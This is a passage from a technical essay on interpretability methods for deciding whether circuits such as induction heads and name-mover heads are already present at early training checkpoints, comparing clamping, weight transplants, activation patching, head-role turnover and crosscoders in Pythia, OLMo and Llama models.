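From these curves, Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches queries to keys, and the third copies the label to the output. Most earlier work focused on the matching and treated the copying as easy.

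They illustrate the interaction with three vectors, a, b and c, which have to reproduce a target through their product:

loss = ½ Σ (target aᵢbⱼcₖ − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

The sum runs over every combination of entries. When all three vectors are zero, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so training that starts nearby moves slowly. Singh and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size ε in a downward direction reduces the loss by an amount proportional to ε³, compared with ε² for two vectors. For a step of 0.01, ε³ is a millionth and ε² is a ten-thousandth. More parts make the plateau longer because each small step reduces the loss by less.

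A separate experiment supports the division into subcircuits. Adding more character classes made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while adding more labels made copying take much longer but not matching. Either change delayed the phase change in the complete network. Each subcircuit therefore responded to a different property of the data, which would be hard to explain if the subcircuits were only a convenient description.

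The evidence is weaker for the previous-token subcircuit. None of the clamps left it as the only thing to learn, so its smooth growth is inferred from what happened when the researchers supplied it. The subcircuits also share heads. In the full network, ablating the five first-layer heads that do not attend to the previous token cut accuracy to 34%, even with the second layer's attention patterns held fixed. Those heads evidently help with copying, although the main copying step happens in the second layer. Treating even this small network as a product of separate numbers is therefore a simplification.

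### Why clamping and checkpoint tests give different answers

Clamping changes training itself, so a clamped run produces a different network from the original one. The clamped run's loss curve shows how fast a part can learn when the parts it works with are ready, while testing a fixed checkpoint shows how far that part has developed in a run where they were not.

Singh and colleagues compared two ways of setting b and c to their target values. In the first, they trained all three vectors normally, then substituted the targets for b and c at each checkpoint and measured the loss. The resulting loss curve for a still had a plateau and a sudden drop. In the second, they held b and c at their targets throughout training, and a improved smoothly from the start. In normal training, a had stayed poor because b and c provided almost no training signal for it, and substituting their targets afterwards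 did not improve a itself.

The same thing happened in the real network. At each checkpoint of a normal run, they gave the induction head perfect attention and measured the loss to test whether the network could already copy the right label once it had found it. Copying developed sooner than the rest of the circuit, but it also improved suddenly. So the network did not spend the plateau with a finished copying circuit and only the matching left to develop.

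This result limits both opposing views. A sudden improvement in one part across checkpoints doesn't show that the part is hard to learn or had to form all at once, and a smooth curve under clamping doesn't show that the part grew smoothly in the original run. For this reason, Singh and colleagues call measurements on checkpoints correlational, even when each measurement involves an ablation.

Clamping has problems of its own. The clamp on steps 1 and 2 gave the induction head its matching and copying information separately, whereas in a normal network the two overlap in the residual stream. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the task somewhat easier. The result also depends on how many heads are clamped. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely, probably because some of them were needed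 for copying. An experimenter who tried only the second version might have concluded that previous-token attention is harmful.

A further experiment used an imperfect clamp. As the head's attention to the correct label was weakened, the smooth loss curve gradually turned back into the usual plateau and drop. But when the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly, because the network learned to subtract that label from the two in the context. A head can therefore be useful even when it attends to the wrong label, so an attention score alone is a poor test of whether a part exists.

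Compute and access to training data also determine which method researchers can use. Singh and colleagues' standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration as a checkpoint test because it requires training, although clamped networks may need far fewer iterations. Outsiders studying a large language model often lack the training data and may have only saved checkpoints.

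### What a successful transplant shows

The two-part model also clarifies what happens when an experimenter moves material into an early checkpoint:

- A weight transplant of the second part gives a contribution of u, because the mature part works with whatever the early model supplies.
- An activation graft of the second part's output gives a contribution of 1 whatever u is, because the output already includes the work of the mature first part.
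- An activation graft of the first part's output gives a contribution of v, and so tests whether the early model can use it.

If a weight transplant rescues the behaviour, the early model must already have supplied the transplanted component with usable inputs, and its later layers must have been able to use the component's output. A graft that rescues the behaviour shows only that the later layers could use that output. If the grafted component is close to the model's final output, this may mean little more than that the early model can turn an answer into a prediction.

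Neither result shows why the surroundings were ready. They may have developed because they helped with another task, as in the number-filling network, where copying required the number embeddings long before the network could fill gaps. A rescue also doesn't show that the early model had begun to develop the missing part. In the two-part model, patching in the mature v gives a contribution of 0.9 whether the early v was 0.1 or 0.

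### Why a failed transplant is ambiguous

If a transplant does nothing, the simplest explanation is that u is 0. But u and v stand for vectors in a real network, and the mature second part reads only certain directions of the residual stream. The early first part may write the right information in other directions. If θ is the angle between the direction that one part writes and the direction that the other reads, the contribution becomes

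contribution = u × v × cos(θ)

If both parts of the early model are at 0.3 and aligned with each other, they contribute 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Transplanting a mature v of 1 raises this to 0.3 if it reads the same direction, but the contribution is only 0.15 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Beyond about 73 degrees, the transplant leaves the model worse off than before even though the first part was already present and working, so a transplant can produce a false negative.

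A mismatch of sign is the extreme case. If u and v are both −0.3, the contribution is still 0.09, but replacing v with 1 changes it to −0.3. Singh and colleagues have the same problem with their three vectors, because reversing the signs of a and b leaves the product unchanged.

Two random directions are usually close to perpendicular when there are many dimensions. In d dimensions, the typical size of the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√d, which is 0.125 for the 64 dimensions of Singh and colleagues' network and about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If two networks learned their directions independently, a transplant between them would nearly always fail.

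Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer of a new network to that of a fully trained one and let the second layer learn. Learning was much faster when both networks had started from the same random parameters. First layers from two networks that had started from different parameters could also find and copy the previous token, but they wrote the result in directions that did not suit the new second layer. The researchers therefore clamped activations instead of weights.

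Two checkpoints of one run share their starting parameters, so their directions should match better than those of separate networks. The suppressing-head transplant also worked across most of a training run, from step 143,000 back to step 1,000 or 2,000. But a mature part may still be poorly aligned with a very early checkpoint, and a failed transplant does not show whether it was.

Transplanting both parts together would remove the mismatch between them, but it would also defeat the purpose of the test, because the early model would no longer supply either part. One could instead fit a rotation that converts the early model's directions into those the mature part takes as input, but a flexible enough conversion could learn some of the missing computation itself.

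### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Three studies show how these interpretations work in larger language models. All three compare models before and after fine-tuning or another stage of post-training, rather than across an abrupt transition. They are therefore useful for judging the methods but provide little evidence about how abilities first appear.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking. The model reads a list of what is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and then has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although neither had been trained on the box task.

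Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and tested the same heads in the other models. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average and left the MLPs in place. The circuit matched the full accuracy of Llama-7B and reached 73% and 72% in the arithmetic models, while random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. So the original heads still accounted for most of the improved ability. But when they searched the arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one, so fine-tuning had also added components.

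In this circuit, some heads gather information about the structure of the list, others compute the position of the right object and pass it on, and a last group, the value fetchers, attends to that position and retrieves the object. To find out which of these stages had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and an arithmetic model on the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads from the arithmetic model into Llama-7B, a method they call cross-model activation patching. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the arithmetic model, and copying the output of the heads that transmit position also gave a substantial gain.

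Prakash and colleagues remark that the models could have used completely different directions for this information, so the success of the patch shows that the directions stayed compatible. In the toy model's terms, cos(θ) remained well above zero. The result for the value fetchers is otherwise less informative than it looks, because their output already contains the object that the better model found, and Llama-7B had little left to do but name it. The position heads are a stronger test because Llama-7B still had to use the position to fetch the object with its own heads.

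Sun and colleagues transplanted weights as well as patching activations, so the two methods can be compared. Their main example was an instruction to answer entirely in capital letters, tested in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Activation patching picked out mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight transplants picked out mostly MLP neurons in the early layers, with limited overlap between the two sets.

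Ablating a few of those middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but transplanting their parameters into the base model recovered little of it. Transplanting the early neurons worked much better, as the product predicts if the neurons are u and the heads are v. A mature head's output already contains the signal, but its parameters can only pass on a signal that the base model produces. Tracing the inputs of the 20 most important heads backwards led to many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of 0.51 on this task and 0.35 across six tasks.

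The early neurons also depended on one another. Ablating a fairly small set of them made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. Later neurons behaved more additively, each contributing separately to the output. The abrupt collapse could come from parts whose effects multiply, but redundancy could also produce it, since a group of backups fails only when enough of them are gone.

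The comparison of heads with neurons is not entirely fair, because Sun and colleagues transplanted all the parameters of each neuron but transplanted heads without their key and value matrices. Some heads may have done badly because they were incomplete.

The writer–reader experiment in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, which joins the earlier layers of one checkpoint to the later layers of another, tests most directly whether two checkpoints use compatible directions. The model is Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. For a pair of additions that differ in whether a 1 is carried into a certain column, the effect of the carry is

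carry effect = m(states from the opposite-carry problem) − m(states from the same problem)

Here m is a difference in log probability that measures how much more likely the reader rates the digit that the opposite carry would produce. The second term uses the same input to control for damage from joining two checkpoints.

If post-training had rotated the directions that encode the carry, a writer and reader from the same checkpoint should work together better than a mixed pair. The interaction measures this advantage by subtracting the carry effects of the two mixed pairs from those of the two matched pairs. A clearly positive value would be evidence of a mismatch.

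The main test could not address this question because, on 64 controlled problems, copying the states of eight tokens had almost no effect even within one checkpoint. The average carry effects were −0.006 and −0.016 nats, and the model never gave the complete answer that the opposite carry implied. The study then used additions that the models had worked out in freely generated text. Of 128 pairs, only 15 had complete solutions with a clear place to make the swap. In these, the carry effect on the digit was positive for all four combinations, between 0.21 and 0.38 nats at layer 27. The interaction was −0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.084 to 0.030.

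One would expect an interaction near zero if both checkpoints encoded the carry in the same way. But the controlled test had failed, so the copied states may not have isolated the carry. If the patch doesn't reliably transfer a carry within one checkpoint, comparing its effects across checkpoints can't show whether the encoding changed. The study treats the 15 pairs as exploratory, and its result is best read as inconclusive.

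### Two meanings of "present"

Calling a mechanism "present" at an early checkpoint can mean that the checkpoint contains causal parts of it, which would produce the ability if someone supplied the rest. It can also mean that the mechanism already contributes to the model's answers. Transplants and grafts test for the parts, while ablation and the isolation test measure the contribution. An early model with u at 0.9 and v at 0 has one of the parts, but the mechanism does not yet contribute to its answers.

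Induction in Pythia may be a real example of such a model. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the 1-billion-parameter model already has heads that attend strongly to the previous token at step 512, before induction heads usually form. Their selectivity for that token is 74, well above the threshold of 30. But ablating them slightly improves the model's predictions. If the induction head has not formed yet, these heads have nothing to multiply with.

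The attention pattern doesn't show whether the early heads are a causal part, however. A head that attends to the previous token may not yet copy anything useful from it, which is the second of the five steps above. The same study also found that heads can have an effect before their expected attention pattern forms. In OLMo at step 1,000, ablating heads that later attend to the first token of the text did harm before they had begun to do so. Transplanting a mature induction head into the step-512 model would be a better test, since it would show whether the early heads supply something that the mature head can use.

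Counting parts can also make it too easy to conclude that a mechanism is present. Every mechanism needs token embeddings and a way to convert the final vector into scores, and even an untrained network has some version of these. With enough transplanted mature parts, almost any checkpoint could produce the ability. Making the same transplant at step 0 and at several later checkpoints helps guard against this. If the rescue works only after some training, the early model must have learned something that the mechanism can use. If it works equally well at step 0, the transplanted part didn't need anything that training had added to the rest of the network.

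Judging only by whether the job gets done, by contrast, would count the first part of an induction circuit as absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, even if that part had not changed and only the second part had formed. This standard is right for finding out what a checkpoint can do now, but it is a poor guide to how much training remains. In the two-part model, a checkpoint with strengths of 0.9 and 0 needs only the second part to reach almost the full ability, while a checkpoint with two zeros needs both parts, yet ablation gives the same result for both checkpoints.

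## Following a mechanism whose components change roles

Attention heads can change roles during training, whereas the two-part model assumes that each part keeps the same role and only becomes stronger. One head may take on a role early and later lose it to another head, and the model's score may hardly change. An experimenter who finds the important heads in the mature checkpoint and ablates them in an early one will then see no effect, so the function will look absent even if other heads were already performing it.

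In two of the earlier experiments, some heads changed roles. In the character-labelling network of Singh and colleagues, first-layer heads switched their attention from the previous token to the current one. In Pythia, the heads that copied the repeated name hurt performance when accuracy was at its lowest, but later became useful as a group.

### Components, roles and algorithms

Whether two checkpoints contain the same mechanism depends on what the experimenter follows:

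- A named component is a fixed place in the network, such as head 6 in layer 4. The experimenter ablates that head at every checkpoint.
- A functional role is a job, such as copying a name to the output. The experimenter scores all the heads for that job at every checkpoint and follows whichever ones do it.
- An algorithm is the way the roles fit together. The experimenter tests whether heads in one role still depend on heads in another.

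Suppose one head copies names early in training and a different head does so at the end. The later head did not copy names before, but the role has existed throughout, and the algorithm may not have changed. Two researchers could then both be right if one, tracking the head, described the run as new construction and the other, tracking the role, described it as gradual growth.

### Heads that hand over their jobs

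Tigges and colleagues followed all three. They studied four tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and completing a span of years with a later year. For each task, they searched for a circuit at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Patching every connection separately at so many checkpoints would take too long. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients:

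estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope of the score with respect to that activation

Their version averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, since the slope at a single point can be misleading. The number of runs needed to estimate every connection doesn't depend on the model's size. They ranked the connections by the size of the estimate and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

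Next, they scored the heads in each circuit for the roles of induction head, name mover, successor head and copy suppression head. A name mover copies the correct name to the output. A successor head promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and helps with the task about years. A copy suppression head lowers the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict again.

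In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (near step 2,000) and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion (near step 14,000). Its main successor, head 9 in layer 5, lost the role towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 became stronger in it. The model's performance stayed about the same. Anyone who traced the final checkpoint's name movers backwards would miss the head in layer 4 and underestimate how much name copying the model did before step 14,000. Tigges and colleagues suggest that other heads may have compensated for the loss, but they do not determine the cause.

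Some role scores measure a head's effect on the model's logits, so they depend on the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that training reorganises this matrix in Pythia between about steps 512 and 1,600. A head that writes the same vector before and after that period could therefore seem to have gained or lost a role. The paper lists the head scores of Tigges and colleagues among the measurements with this ambiguity. The problem matters little for handovers at step 14,000 or later, but it makes these scores less reliable around the transitions themselves, which often fall in or near that period.

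### Testing whether the algorithm survived

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the final 160-million-parameter model performs IOI. Induction heads provide information about the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use it to steer the name movers towards the other name, which they then copy to the output. Copy suppression heads separately lower the score of the repeated name. The larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its previous occurrence, but the 160-million-parameter model does not.

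They then tested each of these links at earlier checkpoints with path patching, which changes a component's output only along a chosen route, for example from the S-inhibition heads through the name movers to the logits. For each link, they calculated

importance = effect of ablating the heads in that role / effect of ablating every component that could act at the same point

A value of 100% means that the heads in that role account for the whole effect. The researchers chose the heads separately at each checkpoint. A head had to score above 10% on the test for its role, and ablating it had to lower the logit difference.

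None of the values shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Most were above 50%, and the name movers and copy suppression heads together stayed above 70%. This is good evidence that the IOI algorithm can persist even when the heads that carry it out change.

The tests by Tigges and colleagues are much weaker evidence about the transition because they began only once every type of head had appeared in the circuit. They therefore tested whether a complete algorithm persisted, not whether an incomplete or different one came before it. The researchers also looked for the links of the mature algorithm, so if an earlier model had solved some of the prompts in another way, the test would show only that these links explained less of its performance, without identifying the other method.

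### Induction circuits that replace their heads

Induction shows turnover more clearly, because the researcher can directly compare the heads at formation with those at the end of training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu made this comparison for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

At up to ten checkpoints per model, Xu gave the model 2,000 random sequences that contained a pair of tokens AB and later a second A. Xu measured each head's selectivity by dividing its attention from the second A to B by a baseline for other positions. Xu defined the induction circuit at each checkpoint as all heads with a selectivity of at least 50.

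Xu compared the first such circuit in each model with the final one by their Jaccard similarity:

J = number of heads in both circuits / number of heads in either circuit

With a threshold of 50, the overlap was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with thresholds from 30 to 100. The incomplete overlap was not due to heads with selectivities close to the threshold, since the two strongest heads in OLMoE's first circuit fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

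The same overlap can result from different changes in a circuit. The reported counts for Pythia fit a circuit that had five heads at formation, then lost three and gained one, leaving two of the original heads among the final three and an overlap of 2/6. OLMo started with one head and gained two without losing any, which gives 1/3. Freezing the final circuit would therefore miss most of Pythia's early induction heads but none of OLMo's.

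A head can lose its induction pattern and still be useful, so Xu also set the outputs of groups of heads to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Heads ablated | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Three declining induction heads | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | Final induction circuit | – | −3.8 |
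| OLMoE | All declining induction heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | One declining head that became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | One declining head that became an attention sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | Heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

Pythia's declining heads left the circuit. They became attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token of the text regardless of its content, and induction no longer depended on them. The same happened to one declining head in OLMoE.

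Another OLMoE head's selectivity for induction fell from 156 to 1, but it began to attend strongly from the current token to its previous occurrence. Ablating it still caused a 3.1-point drop. Xu concludes that the head moved to another step of the circuit, since induction requires finding a token's earlier occurrence before copying what followed it. A second head supports this reading. It was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never showed an induction pattern, yet ablating it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

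These ablations show that the model needs both heads, but not where their outputs go. Olsson and colleagues describe the induction head itself as finding the earlier occurrence, so a separate head for this purpose would either add to their account or be an alternative to it. Path patching from the duplicate-token heads to the remaining induction heads could show whether the two types of head belong to the same circuit.

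Xu had only one training run per model, so it is unclear which of these changes would recur with another random seed, and induction heads became duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE. Accuracy on the random sequences was just 4% to 5% at the end of training, and a single set of random heads could shift it by several points, so Xu compared each final result with four to eight random sets. The low baseline also makes the two columns hard to compare. Accuracy at formation must have been at least 10.2% to fall by 10.2 points, while the 3.1-point loss at the end was well over half of the remaining accuracy.

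The checkpoints are also too sparse to show when the turnover began. Xu dates the formation of Pythia's circuit to about 6 billion tokens, but separately measured a head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, so the "first" circuit may have had predecessors.

Most of the changes that Xu and Tigges and colleagues documented came after the ability had appeared. These changes show that the mature heads are a poor guide to the circuit that first produced the ability. For the gradual view to hold, other heads must already have been doing the same job before the jump, and these changes don't show that.

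### Two verdicts on the same checkpoint

The choice of heads can determine the outcome of a checkpoint test. Suppose a model's logit difference on IOI is the sum of contributions from four heads, and the transition falls between the early and mature checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
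| Early | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mature | 0.00 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.00 |

In the mature checkpoint, head B alone keeps 90% of the score, so it is the smallest circuit that meets an 80% criterion. An experimenter who tests this same circuit in the early checkpoint finds that ablating it has no effect and that it keeps none of the score in isolation, and concludes that training built the mechanism during the transition.

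Another experimenter runs a new search on the early checkpoint and finds head A, which keeps 90% of the score there. Ablating it lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.10. The experimenter concludes that the mechanism was already present at a quarter of its mature strength.

Both sets of measurements are correct, but the conclusions differ because neither experimenter checked whether heads A and B do the same job. Head A may promote the name that occurs only once, as head B does. Or it may promote whichever name came first, which also gives the right answer, "Mary", in the usual example. Swapping the first two names would distinguish these possibilities, because "Mary" would still be correct but would no longer come first.

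Results from the frozen set are easy to interpret because any change in its effect must come from the model, not from the choice of heads. However, the set misses predecessors such as head A. Testing frozen sets from both ends of training helps. If A matters only early and B only late, the two tests together can show that B took over from A, which neither could show alone. Xu ran a test of this kind by ablating Pythia's declining heads in the final model, and Dahiya and Blondin ran another using copying heads they had selected at the lowest point in accuracy.

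A fresh search can find predecessors, but it also finds a circuit where there is none. In the untrained model, the contributions are noise that adds up to 0.02. Head A alone keeps 0.06, which is 300% of the score, and head C alone keeps 200%, so each passes the 80% test as a one-head circuit. This problem underlies the earlier warning from Tigges and colleagues about circuits found while a model performs badly. Searching only where the model performs well avoids the problem but rules out most checkpoints from before a transition, where a predecessor would be most interesting.

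Searching for roles instead of circuits has a similar problem, because the result depends on the threshold. With Xu's threshold of 50, three heads in the final Pythia model count as induction heads. With a threshold of about 2, which would exclude 99% of the scores for randomly chosen target positions, 33 of the model's 128 heads would count.

Repeated searches can also disagree when nothing in the model has changed. Some of the interchangeable circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found came from repeated searches of the same model with the same type of input. Connections that seemed specific to rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most types of input recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If searches of a single checkpoint can differ this much, low overlap between two checkpoints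 is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

This affects Tigges and colleagues' comparisons of whole circuits. They found that circuits changed less over training in larger models, and that the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. To tell how much of this change was turnover, one would have to compare it with how much the circuit varies between repeated searches of one checkpoint. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend testing each circuit under the conditions that produced the others. For checkpoints, that would mean running the early circuit in the mature model and the mature circuit in the early one. Their procedure can detect genuine differences, since it found circuits that differed in function as well as structure in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

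Some studies test a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected component, not just the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Combining a new search with such a lenient test will make many early checkpoints seem to contain the mechanism.

### Matching features instead of heads

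Another approach is to follow what the model represents, regardless of which heads produce it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. But fitting a dictionary to one checkpoint does not show which of its features correspond to features in another checkpoint's dictionary. He, Shen and colleagues note that matching them afterwards is error-prone, because even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features.

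A crosscoder fits a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once. For an input token x, let a_t(x) be the activation at checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(sum over all t of E_t a_t(x) + b)

reconstruction at checkpoint t = D_t f(x) + b_t

The function σ sets most entries of f(x) to zero, and the nonzero entries show which features are active. The checkpoints share f(x), but each has its own matrix D_t, which holds the direction of every feature at that checkpoint. A feature therefore keeps its identity if it responds to the same inputs, even if its direction changes. The length of its direction in D_t measures how strongly checkpoint t represents it.

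Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Matching features across checkpoints by direction would have failed early on, because most features pointed in almost unrelated directions before and after about step 1,000. To check that the length of a feature's direction vector is a sensible measure of its strength, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The classifiers made fewer errors where the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

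They then tested which features mattered for subject–verb agreement, induction and IOI in the smaller model. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, ranked the features by their average effect over all checkpoints, and removed either the top features or all the others. This method is a compromise between a frozen set and a fresh search, since the set stays the same throughout but does not come from the final checkpoint alone.

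For agreement and induction, at most a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance across the checkpoints. For IOI, removing the top features severely reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that features distinguishing the two names are only part of what the task requires. Even the successful isolation tests are less demanding than isolating a circuit, because they filter the activations of one layer and leave the other layers intact.

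Features also replaced one another in the same role. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb or the end of that phrase. Three of the later features each made the largest contribution at different times. Following features therefore makes the successive contributors easier to identify, but it does not remove role drift.

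Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time in Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. They measured a feature's effect as the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form when the feature's activation is set to zero, again using gradients to approximate the ablation. For each feature, they then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

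relative effect at t = |effect at t| / sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints compared

In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. The researchers compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at these checkpoints, so its role shrank. A feature for prepositions had relative effects of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy had levelled off by the last two checkpoints, and many important features were common to both, but others mattered at only one, so the mechanism changed while performance stayed stable, as with induction heads.

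Because this formula uses absolute values, it hides a feature's switch between helping and harming. A feature that helps by 0.5 at one checkpoint and harms by 0.5 at another gets a relative effect of 0.5 at each, as if it had helped equally at both. In IOI, the effect of patching the second mention changes sign during training, so a reader relying on this measure alone could mistake a reversal for continuity. The signed effects, which Bayazit and colleagues also plot for the leading features, would show the reversal.

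A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints by the inputs they respond to, not by what later layers do with them, so it can miss a change in a feature's role. For example, a feature for repeated names could first promote the repeated name and later help to suppress it, and the crosscoder would still treat it as one feature. Detecting such a change requires intervening on the feature at each checkpoint.

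Matching can also fail in the other direction and split one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long stretches of repeated text and contributed to induction. Each existed for a separate period of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. On a plot, they would look like three mechanisms replacing one another, but the apparent replacements were partly a product of the dictionary's size. Larger dictionaries divided the training run among more features for this concept, while each checkpoint after step 2,000 had almost exactly one, whatever the dictionary's size. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and attribute it to small changes in which inputs activate the feature.

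The penalty that keeps most features inactive can cause similar errors. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, avoids the common L1 form of this penalty because earlier work had linked it to two problems. L1 can shrink a feature almost to nothing in one model even though that model represents the concept, and it can give two models separate features for a concept they share. Either error would make a function that persisted across checkpoints look new. Bayazit and colleagues describe a loss function with a penalty of this type, while Ge and colleagues used one that levels off for strongly active features.

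Dates based on features may also differ from dates based on heads. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Ge and colleagues found that previous-token features arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads usually form in Pythia well before then, so dating induction by these features alone would place it well after the transition. The two results need not conflict, because a feature in one middle layer may become distinct long after heads elsewhere have begun to copy.

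Crosscoders are also least informative for the comparisons that matter most to this dispute. Bayazit and colleagues report that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that crosscoders comparing checkpoints far apart in training have more features that never activate and reconstruct the activations slightly less well. They also caution that gradient estimates do not strictly establish causal effects. If a crosscoder matches a feature in a pre-transition checkpoint to a mature one, that feature is therefore best treated as a candidate for direct ablation at the earlier checkpoint.

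## Whether a weak effect at an early checkpoint means absence

Direct ablation at an early checkpoint often changes almost nothing, even when the experimenter has chosen the right components. On the construction view, this is because the mechanism does not exist yet. But the test may have missed a working mechanism. The model may have scored too low for a drop in performance to show, the replacement value may have had effects of its own, or other components may have compensated for the ablated one.

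### When there is little to remove

When a model performs near chance, ablating a component that helps it can lower its accuracy only slightly. If a model chooses between two names and is right on 51% of prompts, removing whatever lifts it above chance would lower its accuracy by one percentage point. On 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the experimenter would probably not notice the drop. The induction-head ablations had the same limitation before the transition.

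The problem gets worse when researchers convert the result of an isolation test into a percentage:

recovered fraction = (circuit − corrupted) / (full − corrupted)

"Full" is the intact model's score, "corrupted" is its score when the relevant information is missing, and "circuit" is its score when only the circuit has that information. Suppose the circuit truly recovers half of the gap between the corrupted and full scores at both an early and a mature checkpoint, and the measured circuit score can be off by 0.04 in either direction.

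| Checkpoint | Full − corrupted | True recovery | With an error of +0.04 | With an error of −0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 50% | 130% | −30% |
| Mature | 4.00 | 50% | 51% | 49% |

The same error shifts the result by 80 percentage points at the early checkpoint and by one point at the mature one. Errors in the gap itself can distort the result more. If the early gap is measured as 0.01 instead of 0.05, the circuit appears to recover 250% of the gap.

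The recovered fraction fails completely when the intact model prefers the wrong answer. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the logit difference on IOI was −0.753 when accuracy was lowest. If the corrupted score were zero, a circuit that preferred the correct name by 0.4 would have a recovered fraction of −53%, and a better circuit would score even lower.

Reporting the effect in its original units, with a confidence interval, is safer. If ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference by 2.5 at maturity and by 0.02 at an early checkpoint, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.10 for the early effect, then the early effect is unlikely to be more than 4% of the mature one. That is good evidence that the circuit contributed very little at the early checkpoint. With an interval from −1.0 to 1.04, the same estimate would be almost useless. More prompts narrow the interval, but slowly. If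 the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, its average has a standard error of 0.1 over 100 prompts and 0.01 over 10,000.

### How the score can hide or invent an effect

Accuracy changes only when an ablation changes which answer the model ranks first. Suppose an early model prefers the wrong name by 1.0 logits on every prompt, even though the candidate mechanism adds 0.4 in favour of the right one. Ablating the mechanism lowers the logit difference from −1.0 to −1.4, but accuracy stays at zero. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for exploratory work partly for this reason. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a researcher using accuracy credits the whole effect to whichever of many contributors happens to push the model over the threshold.

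Probability is continuous, but it depends exponentially on the logits. Suppose a component always adds 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and all other answers have negligible probability. If the rest of the model leaves the difference at −6, the component raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2% to 1.8%. If the rest leaves it at −1, the component raises that probability from 27% to 73%. An experimenter who scored two such checkpoints by probability would see the ablation effect grow from under 2 percentage points to 46, although the component had not changed.

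The logit difference gives the correct value of 2 in both cases, which makes it the better score for comparing checkpoints. However, it can increase because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that damaging the whole model can therefore look like an improvement if the wrong answer was ahead.

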